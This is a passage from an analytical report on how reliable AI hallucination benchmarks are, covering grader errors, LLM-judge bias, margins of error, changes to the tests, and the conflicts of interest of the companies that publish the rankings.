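A grader this accurate can still distort the score of a very good model. In the first check, more than a quarter of the 56 answers it marked wrong were right. The share was that high because the person answering made so few mistakes. If the AA-Omniscience grader also rejected 1.6% of right answers, those errors would account for about 1.3 of Fable 5.2's 12 wrong marks per hundred questions. The AA-Omniscience grader is much newer than the one OpenAI used in 2024 and may well do better, but Artificial Analysis hasn't published an error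 rate for it.

Haas and colleagues looked for the replies that were hardest to grade by having the SimpleQA grader mark each reply ten times, with a setting that made its verdicts vary more. They then read the replies on which the verdicts differed most. Some gave the right answer but also corrected the question. Others were nearly right. For example, one model was asked how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. It answered three a minute, or 180 an hour, while the answer in the key was 200. The grader was also inconsistent about whether a reply that disputed the question counted as an attempt.

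### Rules for numbers that conflict

The instructions to the AA-Omniscience grader leave some of these cases unclear. Jackson and colleagues published the prompt, which adapts OpenAI's SimpleQA prompt with new examples. The prompt requires a numerical answer to match the key to its last significant figure, but the examples don't all follow that rule.

| Key | Reply | Grade in the prompt | Origin of the example |
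|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 100.2 million | Correct | AA-Omniscience |
| 28 (in millions) | 28.1 million | Partially correct | AA-Omniscience |
| 1.73 m | 1.75 | Correct | SimpleQA |

The replies in the first two rows each have one more digit than the key and round to it, but their grades differ. The third reply has the wrong last digit and still passes. OpenAI included this example, about the height of SimpleQA's first author, Jason Wei, to show that a reply can omit the unit if the question specifies it. The example could easily lead a grader to accept small numerical errors.

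The question about coal coke from the start of the report has the same problem. The answer key gives 24.8, so a reply of 24.83 is correct by the first example and partially correct by the second. A reply of 24.9 is wrong under the written rule, but a grader might accept it by analogy with the third example.

The prompt is also inconsistent about extra detail in words. One rule makes a reply partially correct if it gives more detail than the key. But when the key is the acronym "NAS", the prompt's own example accepts a reply that also spells it out.

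A stricter grader can make a model look less prone to hallucination. If the grader marked one in every hundred of Fable 5.2's answers partially correct instead of correct, the model's accuracy would fall from 79% to 78% and its net score from 67 to 66. But its hallucination rate would improve from 57% to 55%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be a share of 22 failures instead of 21.

Artificial Analysis keeps the same four grades in its description of version 1.1 and names the new grader, but it doesn't include a grading prompt, so it is unclear whether the conflicting examples are still in use.

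SimpleQA Verified handles numbers more clearly because each numerical key includes the range of answers that count as correct. Haas and colleagues require an exact match for small counts and allow a margin of about 1% for medium-sized quantities and about 5% for very large ones. For example, the question about United Nations volunteers in 2019 has a key of 8,282 and an accepted range of 8,199 to 8,365, so a reply of 8,333, which the old grader marked wrong, now counts as correct.

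The ranges could also give full credit to a plausible made-up figure. Another question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The key is 2,111,578, but the accepted range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Still, a reader can see the limits of a range and disagree with them, which is harder with a general rule about significant figures.

Google also changed how its grader treats a list of guesses. If a model says that Barack Obama's children might be Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, the original SimpleQA prompt counts the reply as incorrect. SimpleQA Verified counts such a reply as not attempted unless the model settles on one candidate. Both count a hedged reply that offers a single wrong name as incorrect, which closes part of the hedging loophole in AA-Omniscience.

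### Correct detail marked as hallucination

A grader also needs a rule for true statements that the key doesn't mention. Suppose the question is who wrote *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the key is "George Orwell", and a model replies that George Orwell wrote it and published it in 1949. The date is correct, but the key doesn't support it. A grader that treats the key as a source document will flag the reply, as it would flag a summary that added a fact missing from its source.

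*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 300 questions from three public sets that cover trivia, questions that require combining several facts, and common misconceptions. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, each answered every question. One person labelled all 900 answers, counting an answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the key or contained a false specific claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of them. Their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

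Seven models then judged the same 900 answers under different prompts. One prompt used a faithfulness standard, which requires the key to support what the answer says. Another used a standard of factual correctness and distinguished answers that contradict the key from those that add to it. The table adds up the results for the three answering models. A false alarm is an answer that the judge called a hallucination and the person did not. The person found 401 hallucinations and 499 sound answers.

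| Judge | False alarms, faithfulness prompt | Missed, faithfulness prompt | False alarms, correctness prompt | Missed, correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 172 | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 278 | 48 | 95 | 122 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 181 | 61 | 51 | 136 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

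GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were the two strongest judges, but under the faithfulness prompt GPT-5.4 had the most false alarms, flagging 76% of the sound answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the fewest. Changing the prompt brought their false-alarm rates close together. A ranker that chose its judge by general ability alone could have picked either model.

Two further tests support the explanation that the judge flagged sound answers because they contained extra detail. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra detail from a set of answers, the share of sound answers that the judge flagged fell from 53% to 23%. They also checked whether the correctness prompt worked better simply because it was more structured. A structured version of the faithfulness prompt brought no detectable improvement, and a shorter version of the correctness prompt worked about as well as the full one, so the improvement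 came from how the correctness prompt defined a hallucination.

A better definition didn't help every judge. With the correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations, although all seven judges had passed a check on simple made-up cases. A ranker that tests its grader only on easy examples could overlook such a failure.

AA-Omniscience should have less of this problem because it asks for only the answer. Its published prompt also gives a partial mark to a reply with extra detail, so the model loses credit but isn't counted as wrong. The risk is greater in tests that let models answer in full sentences and then compare those answers with a short key. Even there, the error counts depend on one person's labels for answers by three small models, and newer models might add more or less false detail.

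### How far to trust a single verdict

Two recent papers suggest how accurately a grader can judge individual replies. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of models that choose between two answers by majority vote. On HaluEval, a test of hallucination detection, a panel of six was wrong on 19% of items. On four other tests, the panels were wrong on 21% to 37%.

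Agreement among the judges didn't guarantee that they were right. Models often learn from overlapping text and go through similar training, so they can agree for the same bad reason. Ba and colleagues therefore estimate three other warning signs: how strongly the panel leans towards one answer, how far each judge's confidence departs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and how much the verdict shifts under changes that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of the two answers. They combine the three into a risk score without needing to know the right answers.

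On HaluEval, 7.9% of verdicts were wrong in the half of the items with the lowest risk scores, compared with 19% overall. A ranker could accept those verdicts and have people check the rest. But the best of the simpler methods did almost as well, at 8.1%, and an error rate of about 8% is still too high to separate two models with close scores.

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) used a much better grader in *Refusing the Impossible*. They tested 17 models on impossible programming requests, such as using a software package that doesn't exist, and on similar requests that are possible. The grader, Claude Opus 4.6, classified each reply as a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. It agreed with people on 130 of 138 hand-labelled replies (94%), and found all 41 refusals and 42 of the 45 hallucinations.

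The grader had help that a ranker can't always provide. Each request came with a note stating the facts, for example that nobody had ever published the package. Dasu and colleagues also adjusted the grader's rules to match human labels. People first labelled the replies without seeing the grader's labels, but they then re-examined every disagreement, which could have moved some of their labels towards the grader's. Agreement was only 67% on the finer question of how a model had hallucinated, such as confidently or with a warning.

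Reading the results also showed that when a model ran out of space before answering, the grader often called the empty reply a refusal, apparently because the note explained that the task was impossible. An overall agreement figure would hide this mistake. Dasu and colleagues added a fixed rule for these cases, which covered 33 of the 6,137 replies. By comparison, HHEM did little better than chance on the hard summaries in FaithBench.

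### Graders from the same family as the models they mark

A grading model may also give higher scores to models from its own company. Ba and colleagues cite earlier research that found this bias, and Dasu and colleagues list self-preference among the known biases of model judges. It was unlikely to affect their own test, because a Claude model graded the answers and none of the 17 models tested came from Anthropic.

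The labelling study provides a small test of whether models favour themselves, since Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B judged their own answers as well as each other's. Under the faithfulness prompt, Gemma overstated its own hallucination rate by 18 percentage points, more than it overstated Llama's (13) or Mistral's (9). Under the correctness prompt, it understated its own rate by 8 points and Mistral's by 15. Llama also understated Mistral's rate by more than its own under that prompt. These results show no consistent favouritism, but they cover only two small models judging themselves, and Valjakka and colleagues warn against reading them as proof that self-evaluation is fair.

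Grading short answers against a key probably leaves less room for favouritism than choosing the better of two essays, because it is usually clear whether a name matches the key. Favouritism could still affect borderline cases, such as the numbers and hedged guesses above. If a lenient grader marked one wrong answer as right in every hundred questions, the net score would rise by two points, which is as large as the gap between Fable 5.2's two highest-scoring effort settings.

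OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original AA-Omniscience questions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the replies. Jackson and colleagues chose the Gemini model because it agreed with human grading more closely than GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a Qwen model did. That is a good reason, but they don't report how closely any of the models agreed with human grading or how many replies people graded. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis changed the grader to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and its methodology doesn't explain why. The company uses the same model to grade two other tests in its Intelligence Index, so convenience may have played a part. The change also makes scores harder to compare over time.

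The top of the table doesn't suggest a large bias. An Anthropic model had the highest net score at launch, when the grader was a Google model, and another Anthropic model has it now, with an OpenAI grader. GPT-5 wrote the questions and still had a net score of about −10. There could still be a bias of one or two points. Artificial Analysis could test for it by having graders from several companies mark the same stored replies, then checking whether, and by how much, each company's models score higher with that company's grader.

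Artificial Analysis already uses several graders in another test, AA-Briefcase, which has models work on simulated office projects. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, share the grading, which the company says is meant to reduce bias towards a judge's own model family. But only one of the three decides each check, so if a judge favours its own family, the arrangement cuts the effect to about a third without removing it. Models from companies without a judge on the panel, such as DeepSeek, would get no advantage from this favouritism.

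A majority vote among three judges limits one judge's bias more, because a biased judge can change the verdict only when the other two disagree. It also removes many random mistakes. Three judges that each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, would reach a wrong majority verdict on only 2.8% of replies. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 10%. In the labelling study, all seven judges had more false alarms than misses under the faithfulness prompt, so a vote among them would probably have kept much of the bias.

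A panel can't correct a false key either, since every judge compares the reply with the same key. People would have to check the keys, but not all of them. The grader marked about 360 of Fable 5.2's replies to the 3,000 questions wrong. Checking those replies against good sources would uncover both false keys and right answers that the grader rejected. Checking a random sample of the replies marked right would show how often wrong answers were accepted.

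## Whether scores repeat and rankings agree

A model's score could vary even if the answer key and the grader were perfect. The model may answer the same question differently on another run, and it might score higher or lower on a different set of questions. Its score also depends on the settings the ranker chooses and can change when the ranker revises the test. On AA-Omniscience, these effects range from less than one point to more than ten, so a reader has to know which of them could explain a given gap between scores.

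### Running the same test again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. Artificial Analysis sets it to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for models that reason before answering, unless the developer recommends another value. At 0 the model takes the most likely option at each step, while at 0.6 two runs can easily produce different answers.

Artificial Analysis still asks each AA-Omniscience question only once. To justify this, Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models. They report that each model's net score had a standard deviation below 0.005 across the runs.

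Jackson and colleagues don't state the scale for their standard deviation of less than 0.005. They probably measured it on a scale from −1 to 1, which would put it below 0.5 on the published scale of −100 to 100. They note that the factor of 100 in their formula only rescales the score, so they probably measured the variation before applying it. On the published scale, 0.005 would be implausibly small. The original test had 6,000 questions, so changing one answer from right to "not attempted" moves the score by 100/6,000, or about 0.017. If nine runs had identical totals and the tenth differed by that one answer, the standard deviation would already be about 0.005. A model running at a temperature of 0.6 is unlikely to be that consistent.

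The current test has half as many questions, which makes each run noisier by a factor of √2. This raises the limit to about 0.7 points, so two runs of the same model should nearly always score within two points of each other, though this estimate relies on models from 2025. Artificial Analysis runs its smaller tests several times, including five attempts at each of 40 physics problems, because a few lucky answers affect those scores much more.

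### A different set of questions

The 3,000 questions are a sample of those that Artificial Analysis could have asked. Another 3,000 from the same sources would give a somewhat different score. Each question adds 1, 0 or −1 to the total, so if *c* is the share of right answers, *w* the share of wrong ones and *n* the number of questions, the 95% margin of error on the net score is

196 × √((*c* + *w* − (*c* − *w*)²)/*n*).

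Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, answers 79% of questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, for a net score of 67. The margin of error is 2.4 points either way, including the randomness of a single run, so the true score is plausibly between about 65 and 69.

The hallucination rate is less certain because it covers only the questions that the model didn't get right. Fable 5.2 has about 630 of these, so its rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. More accurate models have less certain hallucination rates because they leave fewer questions to measure the rate on.

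The margins of error grow quickly when scores are split by subject. The table assumes the model has the same rates in every subject and the questions are divided evenly among six domains and 42 topics.

| Margin of error for Fable 5.2 | Whole test (3,000 questions) | One domain (500) | One topic (about 71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | ±1.5 points | ±4 | ±10 |
| Net score | ±2.4 points | ±6 | ±16 |
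| Hallucination rate | ±4 points | ±10 | ±25 |

The hallucination rate for a single topic is based on about 15 questions. Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on domain results from their 600 published questions, which average 100 per domain, and each topic in the current test has fewer questions than that. Artificial Analysis would need about 2,000 questions on a single topic to reduce the margin of error on its net score to 3 points.

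Jackson and colleagues also advise buyers to choose a model by its performance in their own field. At launch, GPT-5.1 came first in business, Grok 4 in health and in science, and Claude 4.1 Opus in the other three domains. The advice is sensible, but each domain then had only about 1,000 questions, so the score of a model like Claude 4.1 Opus has a margin of error of about 5 points. Some models may have come first because the questions happened to suit them. The risk is greater in the Artificial Analysis charts that divide software engineering further by programming language, because with dozens of models and many small categories, some model will come first by luck.

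### Comparing two models on the same questions

Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 at maximum effort and 65 at the next setting down, each with a margin of 2.4 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the margin on the difference would be about 3.5 points, and a two-point lead would be too small to show that maximum effort is better.

Both settings were given the same questions. If the test happens to include many hard ones, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. Only questions on which the two settings' marks differ can affect the comparison.

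Suppose the two settings got the same mark on 2,700 of 3,000 questions. On 180 of the other 300, the stronger setting was right and the weaker abstained, and on the remaining 120 the reverse happened. The stronger setting leads by 60 questions, or 2 points, with a margin of error of 1.1 points, so the lead is probably real. If the settings had differed on 1,200 questions, split 630 to 570, the lead would still be 2 points, but the margin of error would be 2.3 points and luck could explain the lead.

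Readers can't tell which case applies, because the results table gives only totals, not each model's marks on individual questions. Artificial Analysis could publish a margin of error for the difference between any two models without revealing any questions.

When Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026, it published a comparison of net scores on the public and private questions for 86 models. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the test separates strong models from weak ones on either set, but much weaker evidence about models ranked close together, because a correlation across a very wide range of scores can hide errors of several points. If the 86 scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 would still leave a typical scatter of about 3 points. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues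 also picked the public questions so that the results would match those of the full set, which makes some agreement automatic.

Vectara's margins of error are smaller because it uses more than 7,700 articles. The margin is about 0.4 points for a hallucination rate of 3.3% and about 0.8 points for a rate of 13.6%. Its older set of 1,000 documents was much less precise for the top models. According to The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate*, the two leading models in October 2025 had rates of 0.6% and 0.7%, a difference of about one summary in 1,000.

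### How long the model reasons

Many models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and it can affect scores far more than chance does. On the early 2026 results page from Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 40.7% at high effort, 38.9% at medium, 37.4% at low and 28.1% at minimal. It ranked 14th for accuracy at high effort and 45th at minimal. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 55.9% at high effort to 47.1% at low.

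More reasoning doesn't always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an accuracy of 28.0% with extended reasoning and 28.3% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. A buyer therefore can't adjust scores by a standard amount for reasoning effort. The most relevant row is the one for the setting the buyer will pay for, which may not be the expensive one at the top of the table.

In late October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported a hallucination rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, but in the December table its rate is 4%, the lowest of all. The margin of error on such a rate is about 2 points, so chance can't account for the difference. Effort probably explains this too, since the October figure was for high effort and the December one was for medium.

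The new version of the test could be responsible, but two details make that less likely. Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had a rate of 4% in both October and December, so the new version did not change its result. The third-lowest rate in the December table from Artificial Analysis is 8%, so if the table still includes Carbon at high effort, Carbon's rate there must be about 8% or more. The same model thus seems to have at least twice the hallucination rate on the same test when it reasons for longer.

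The extra reasoning at high effort may lead Carbon to attempt more questions and get many of them right. Its net score could then rise along with its hallucination rate, so high effort isn't necessarily the worse choice. But a company that chose Carbon for its 4% and then ran it at high effort would get different results from those it read about.

### When another model answers

The top rows of the AA-Omniscience table are labeled "Default Fallback", which refers to a feature of Anthropic's service. When a safety filter flags a request to one of the Fable models, Anthropic can pass it to another Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains in its September report on Claude Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, that the default setting sent flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. Those two models produced about 4% of the text across Artificial Analysis's Intelligence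 Index.

The share can be higher on some tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the fallback took over on about 8% of tasks in the Index, mostly scientific questions from AA-Omniscience and two other tests. Fable's score on those questions therefore partly reflects a different model's answers.

Turning off the fallback to another model is not obviously fairer. Without the fallback, a flagged request through Anthropic's API produces a refusal, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A tester can count that refusal as a failure or let the other model answer. Testing with the fallback on measures the service that a customer can buy, while testing with it off comes closer to measuring the model by itself.

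Turning off the fallback model could lower Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience but improve its hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis doesn't say how many of the test's questions the fallback answers for Fable 5.2, so suppose it handles four in every hundred, getting two right and one wrong and abstaining on the fourth. With the fallback off, all four would become refusals, which the grader marks as "not attempted". Fable 5.2 would then have 77 right answers and 11 wrong ones per hundred questions. Its net score would fall from 67 to 66, but its hallucination rate would improve from 57% to 48% (11/23). A safety filter that has nothing to do with knowledge could therefore plausibly move the hallucination rate by more than twice its margin of error.

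### When the ranker changes the test

Artificial Analysis halved the size of AA-Omniscience in version 1.1, correcting some questions, adding others and dropping those that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, though the company notes that the models haven't got worse.

Old and new scores can't be compared directly when a ranker removes questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 15. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 35. If the ranker removes 20 easy questions that the model answered correctly, the model has 40 right and 25 wrong out of 80, and its net score falls to 19. A stronger model with 80 right and 12 wrong, which also answered those 20 correctly, would fall only from 68 to 60. Because the drops differ, subtracting a fixed number of points from the old scores would not convert them to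 new ones.

The hallucination rate stays the same in both cases, because its denominator never included the questions the model got right. Dropping easy questions therefore changes the hallucination rate much less than the net score. The new and corrected questions can still change it.

The grader has also changed. Jackson and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Flash. By the summer of 2026 the grader was Gemini 3 Flash, and on 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced it with GPT-5.6 Luna, two months before version 1.1. The company says it chose the new grader because it agrees strongly with human judgment. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points.

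That change in the Index is small, but AA-Omniscience scores could have shifted more, because they are only one part of the Index. Claude Fable 5, for example, had a net score of 40 in June. In September, after the change of grader, Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which imply a net score of about 43. The questions had not changed, and a three-point rise is too large for an ordinary rerun. The new grader is the most likely cause, though the fallback could also have behaved differently.

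Scores had already changed before then. Between November 2025 and early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53% to 56% and its net score from 13 to 16. Accuracy also rose from 39% to 41% for Grok 4 and from 39% to just under 41% for GPT-5 at high effort. Chance alone would have moved some models up and others down, so the shared rise suggests that something about the marking changed, such as the grader or the answer key.

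These changes matter for anyone who wants to know how fast models are improving. The table lists the highest net score at several dates.

| Date | Leading model | Net score | Questions | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, November 2025 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 | 6,000 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 | 6,000 | A Gemini Flash model |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 6,000 | A Gemini Flash model |
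| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 | 6,000 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 3,000, revised | GPT-5.6 Luna |

The rise from 4.8 to 44 is mostly real, because the leading score rose by 39 points and each change of grader seems to account for only a few. The rise from 44 to 67 is harder to interpret because the model and the questions both changed. Most models lost points in the new version, so Fable 5.2 would probably have scored higher on the old questions, but the two totals don't show by how much. It is safer to compare models tested on the same version, and Artificial Analysis helps by publishing a chart of models' scores on both.

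Vectara made a more drastic change in November 2025, when it replaced its 1,000 short documents with the current set of longer and harder articles. It reports that rates generally rose. Because the documents changed, the more than fivefold rise in the lowest rate, from 0.6% in October to 3.3% in November, does not show that the best available model got worse.

When Vectara switched to harder articles, it also revised its instructions to the models and dropped some older models from the list. It expected the harder articles to raise the rates, and they probably account for most of the increase, but the new instructions could have contributed. To separate the effects, Vectara would have to run some of the same models on the old documents with the new instructions.

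### First on one ranking and outside the top 25 on another

Late in 2025, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first both on AA-Omniscience, by net score, and in Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), with 68.8%. But on Vectara's new leaderboard in the same weeks, it hallucinated in 13.6% of its summaries and missed the top 25. The much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came first there, with 3.3%.

If the three tests measure the same thing, such different winners mean that at least one test is bad, which would be evidence that hallucination rankings are unreliable. But hallucination may not be a single trait. A model might recall facts well but make errors when working from a document, or the reverse.

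Chance is not a plausible explanation, since the gap on Vectara's leaderboard is more than ten points and the margins of error are below one. Comparing rankings that measure similar things is a better test, and those based on closed-book questions largely agree. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and Google DeepMind reports that it made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the closed-book part of FACTS. On SimpleQA Verified, accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The older models also fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and o3 took the first three places on SimpleQA Verified, and their accuracies on AA-Omniscience were within about two points of one another in early 2026.

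Rankings disagree when the task changes. On the early 2026 page from Jackson and colleagues, releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had accuracies between 14% and 18%, compared with 56% for Gemini 3 Pro. Flash-Lite's lack of specialised knowledge matters less when it summarises an article, because the article supplies the facts. The summary needs to stay within the text, and greater knowledge may even make a model more likely to add outside information.

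Part of the conflict also comes from comparing scores that measure different things. Gemini 3 Pro led AA-Omniscience because it answered many questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%, one of the highest among leading models. On hallucination rate, Artificial Analysis and Vectara agree that the model asserted things too readily.

But the two companies' hallucination rates don't always agree either. The Decoder reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. In Vectara's August 2025 table, which used the older and easier documents, the same model hallucinated in only 1.3% of its summaries, close to the best rate. Evidently, a model can often guess instead of abstaining on factual questions and still rarely add unsupported claims to a summary.

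Rankings can differ even within one test. In April 2026, a different model led AA-Omniscience on each of three measures, according to the results page from Jackson and colleagues. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score (33), GPT-5.5 the highest accuracy (57%) and Grok 4.20 the lowest hallucination rate (17%). GPT-5.5's net score was 20, so it must have given wrong answers to about 37% of the questions, compared with about 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

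In a more recent case, from September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis had measured, 67.2%, ahead of Fable 5 at 65.4%. Its hallucination rate was also higher, at 72.6% against 63.6%. These differences cancelled out, and both models had a net score of about 43. Fable 5.1 therefore ranked above Fable 5 on accuracy, below it on hallucination rate and about level with it on net score. This can be explained without measurement error, because the newer model attempted more answers.

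The case for several separate traits is therefore strong, but the rankings could still be unreliable. Sound tests of faithfulness should agree with one another about as well as the closed-book tests do, and the evidence that they do is mixed. FaithBench, which uses human labels, put ten models in nearly the same order as Vectara's older leaderboard, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Seven models appear both in Vectara's August 2025 table and on the leaderboard that Tamber and colleagues built with their more accurate judge, but the rank correlation between those two orders is only about 0.2.

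DeepSeek R1 accounts for much of that. It ranked last of the seven models under Vectara's detector and second under the other judge, and without it the correlation rises to about 0.7. Neither correlation is precise with so few models, and the two leaderboards use different texts and tasks. Still, such a large gap between DeepSeek R1's two ranks is a reason not to trust its place on either list.

Chance and measurement error can explain small gaps, particularly among models with good faithfulness scores, but the Gemini 3 Pro case looks like a real difference between skills. A stronger comparison would run the same models, at fixed settings, on several closed-book tests and several document tests in the same month. If hallucination were one trait, scores from the two kinds of test would agree about as well as scores from tests of the same kind. The published scores come from different months,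 settings and versions, so they can't show how different the two skills are.

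## Whether money and competition distort the rankings

Artificial Analysis earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Vectara sells software that finds and corrects hallucinations, and Google ranks its own models alongside its competitors'. All three have a conflict of interest, but their scores are distorted only if a tester with nothing to gain would have reported different ones.

Several kinds of evidence would show distortion. An outsider might rerun a test through an ordinary customer account and get a lower score than the published one. Models from a ranker's paying customers might do better on its test than on similar tests elsewhere. A developer's models might do well on the published questions but much worse on the secret ones.

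How a conflict of interest might distort a ranking also depends on whom it would help. A ranker that profits from alarm about hallucination has a reason to make every model look bad, which it could do without changing their order, while one that depends on a single developer's money has a reason to rank that developer's models higher.

### Income from the ranked companies

Artificial Analysis founders Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron describe two main groups of customers in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Large companies subscribe to reports on choosing and running AI systems. Companies that build AI pay for private benchmarking, which is separate from the public rankings. Artificial Analysis also sells data, workshops and custom tests, and its page for business customers invites "model labs" to contact it about private benchmarking and launch support.

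A ranker could favour a good customer without making up a score. It might retest the customer's model sooner after a bad result, choose a setting that raises its score, or check the customer's complaints about the answer key more carefully. If only paying developers had someone to complain to, their models would gradually lose fewer marks to errors in the key.

The founders say that "no one pays to be on the website" and that nobody can buy a better result. Hill-Smith adds that the company's work would be pointless if it weren't independent. Subscribers would have little reason to pay for a ranking that developers could buy, so the company has a lot to lose from a scandal. But this risk does more to deter obvious cheating than small favours that nobody would notice.

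Artificial Analysis also has a safeguard against cheating by developers. Before a release, a developer may give the company private access to a model, which might not be the one that customers later get. Artificial Analysis therefore reruns its tests from accounts that don't use its own web domain, so that the developer doesn't know who is running them. Hill-Smith calls this a "mystery shopper" policy, and says that the company tells developers about it and that none has objected, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results.

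This policy is a good check on whether developers serve testers a special model. It wouldn't detect a model that recognises the test questions whoever sends them, or favouritism by Artificial Analysis itself. It would be more convincing with a public record of the checks, including their dates and any differences they found.

Investors are another possible source of pressure on Artificial Analysis. The backers listed on its website include Shawn Wang, who conducted the podcast interview; Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who both joined Meta in 2025; and Adam D'Angelo, who has served on OpenAI's board. A small stake in a benchmarking company gives them little reason to interfere, but the "independent" company still has ties through them to companies it ranks.

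An outsider who knew which developers pay a ranking's publisher could check for favouritism by comparing their models' scores with those of other developers' models, after adjusting for results on similar tests. With 20 models in each group and a typical scatter of four points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 2.5 points. An advantage of one or two points could therefore go undetected, even though it could change the order at the top of the ranking.

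### Selling the detector and the cure

Vectara's leaderboard helps sell the detector behind it. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* begins with the number of organisations that rely on the leaderboard, compares the paid detector, HHEM-2.3, with the company's free version, and ends by offering a 30-day trial. Vectara's post introducing its current test set also ends by recommending the detector, along with a second product, the Hallucination Corrector.

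Vectara launched the corrector on 13 May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vectara launches Hallucination Corrector to increase the reliability of enterprise AI* (2025). The tool finds inaccurate statements, explains the errors and suggests corrections. CIO Dive reported Vectara's claim that the tool brings hallucination rates below 1% for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters. Vectara's chief executive, Amr Awadallah, said at the launch that language models still "fall distressingly short" of the accuracy that regulated industries need. Six months later, Vectara moved its leaderboard to longer and harder articles, and the published rates rose.

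The timing suits a company that sells a remedy for hallucinations, but the rest of the evidence doesn't suggest that Vectara exaggerates the problem. Its older detector missed many hallucinations, as Vectara's own staff helped to show, which made models look better than they were. Vectara could have alarmed its customers more by switching to FaithJudge, the harsher method that Tamber and colleagues developed, but it didn't.

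A corrector can also look better than it is if the same detector guides its corrections and measures the results. Suppose 100 summaries contain hallucinations and the detector finds 75. The corrector repairs those 75, and the detector then reports a hallucination rate of zero, though 25 summaries still contain hallucinations. Any test of the corrector therefore needs human readers or an unrelated detector.

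Vectara's comparison suggests that the paid detector is much better than the free version. On one collection of human-marked summaries, the paid detector found at least 76% of the hallucinated ones at every article length, while the free version never found more than 38%. Others can repeat the comparison because both collections it used are public. However, Vectara didn't include any competitor's detector.

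The difference also makes the leaderboard harder to check, because an outsider who used the free detector would miss most hallucinations in summaries like these. A proper check requires both Vectara's own product and its private articles. Vectara could let an outside group mark a random sample of the summaries by hand without publishing the product or the articles.

### Google ranks Google

Google's FACTS suite ranked Gemini 3 Pro first with a score of 68.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro second with 62.1, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 with 61.8. A Gemini model came first in each of the four tests that make up the score. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the suite, according to the newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko.

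Google took several precautions. Google DeepMind says Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the tests, but Google owns Kaggle. In the search test, every model uses the Brave search engine. For the closed-book test, Cheng and colleagues compared their usual grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a panel that also included models from OpenAI and xAI, and found that the tested models ranked in the same order under both.

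The choice of questions could help or hurt Gemini. Writers of one group of search questions had to check that Gemini 1.5 couldn't answer them, and Google later dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. These filters probably counted against newer Gemini models, which may share some gaps with the older ones. The closed-book test could favor Gemini, because Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed the answers using web search, and Google kept only questions for which a Wikipedia page in the search results supported its answer. Human annotators then checked these questions, but those that confuse Gemini even with a search engine were less likely to reach them.

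Google's choice of formula matters too, because the closed-book test counts accuracy and doesn't penalise wrong answers. The last two columns below are calculated from each model's published accuracy and the share of questions it did not attempt.

| Model | Right | Not attempted | Wrong | Score with one point off per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 1% | 22% | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 2% | 35% | 28 |
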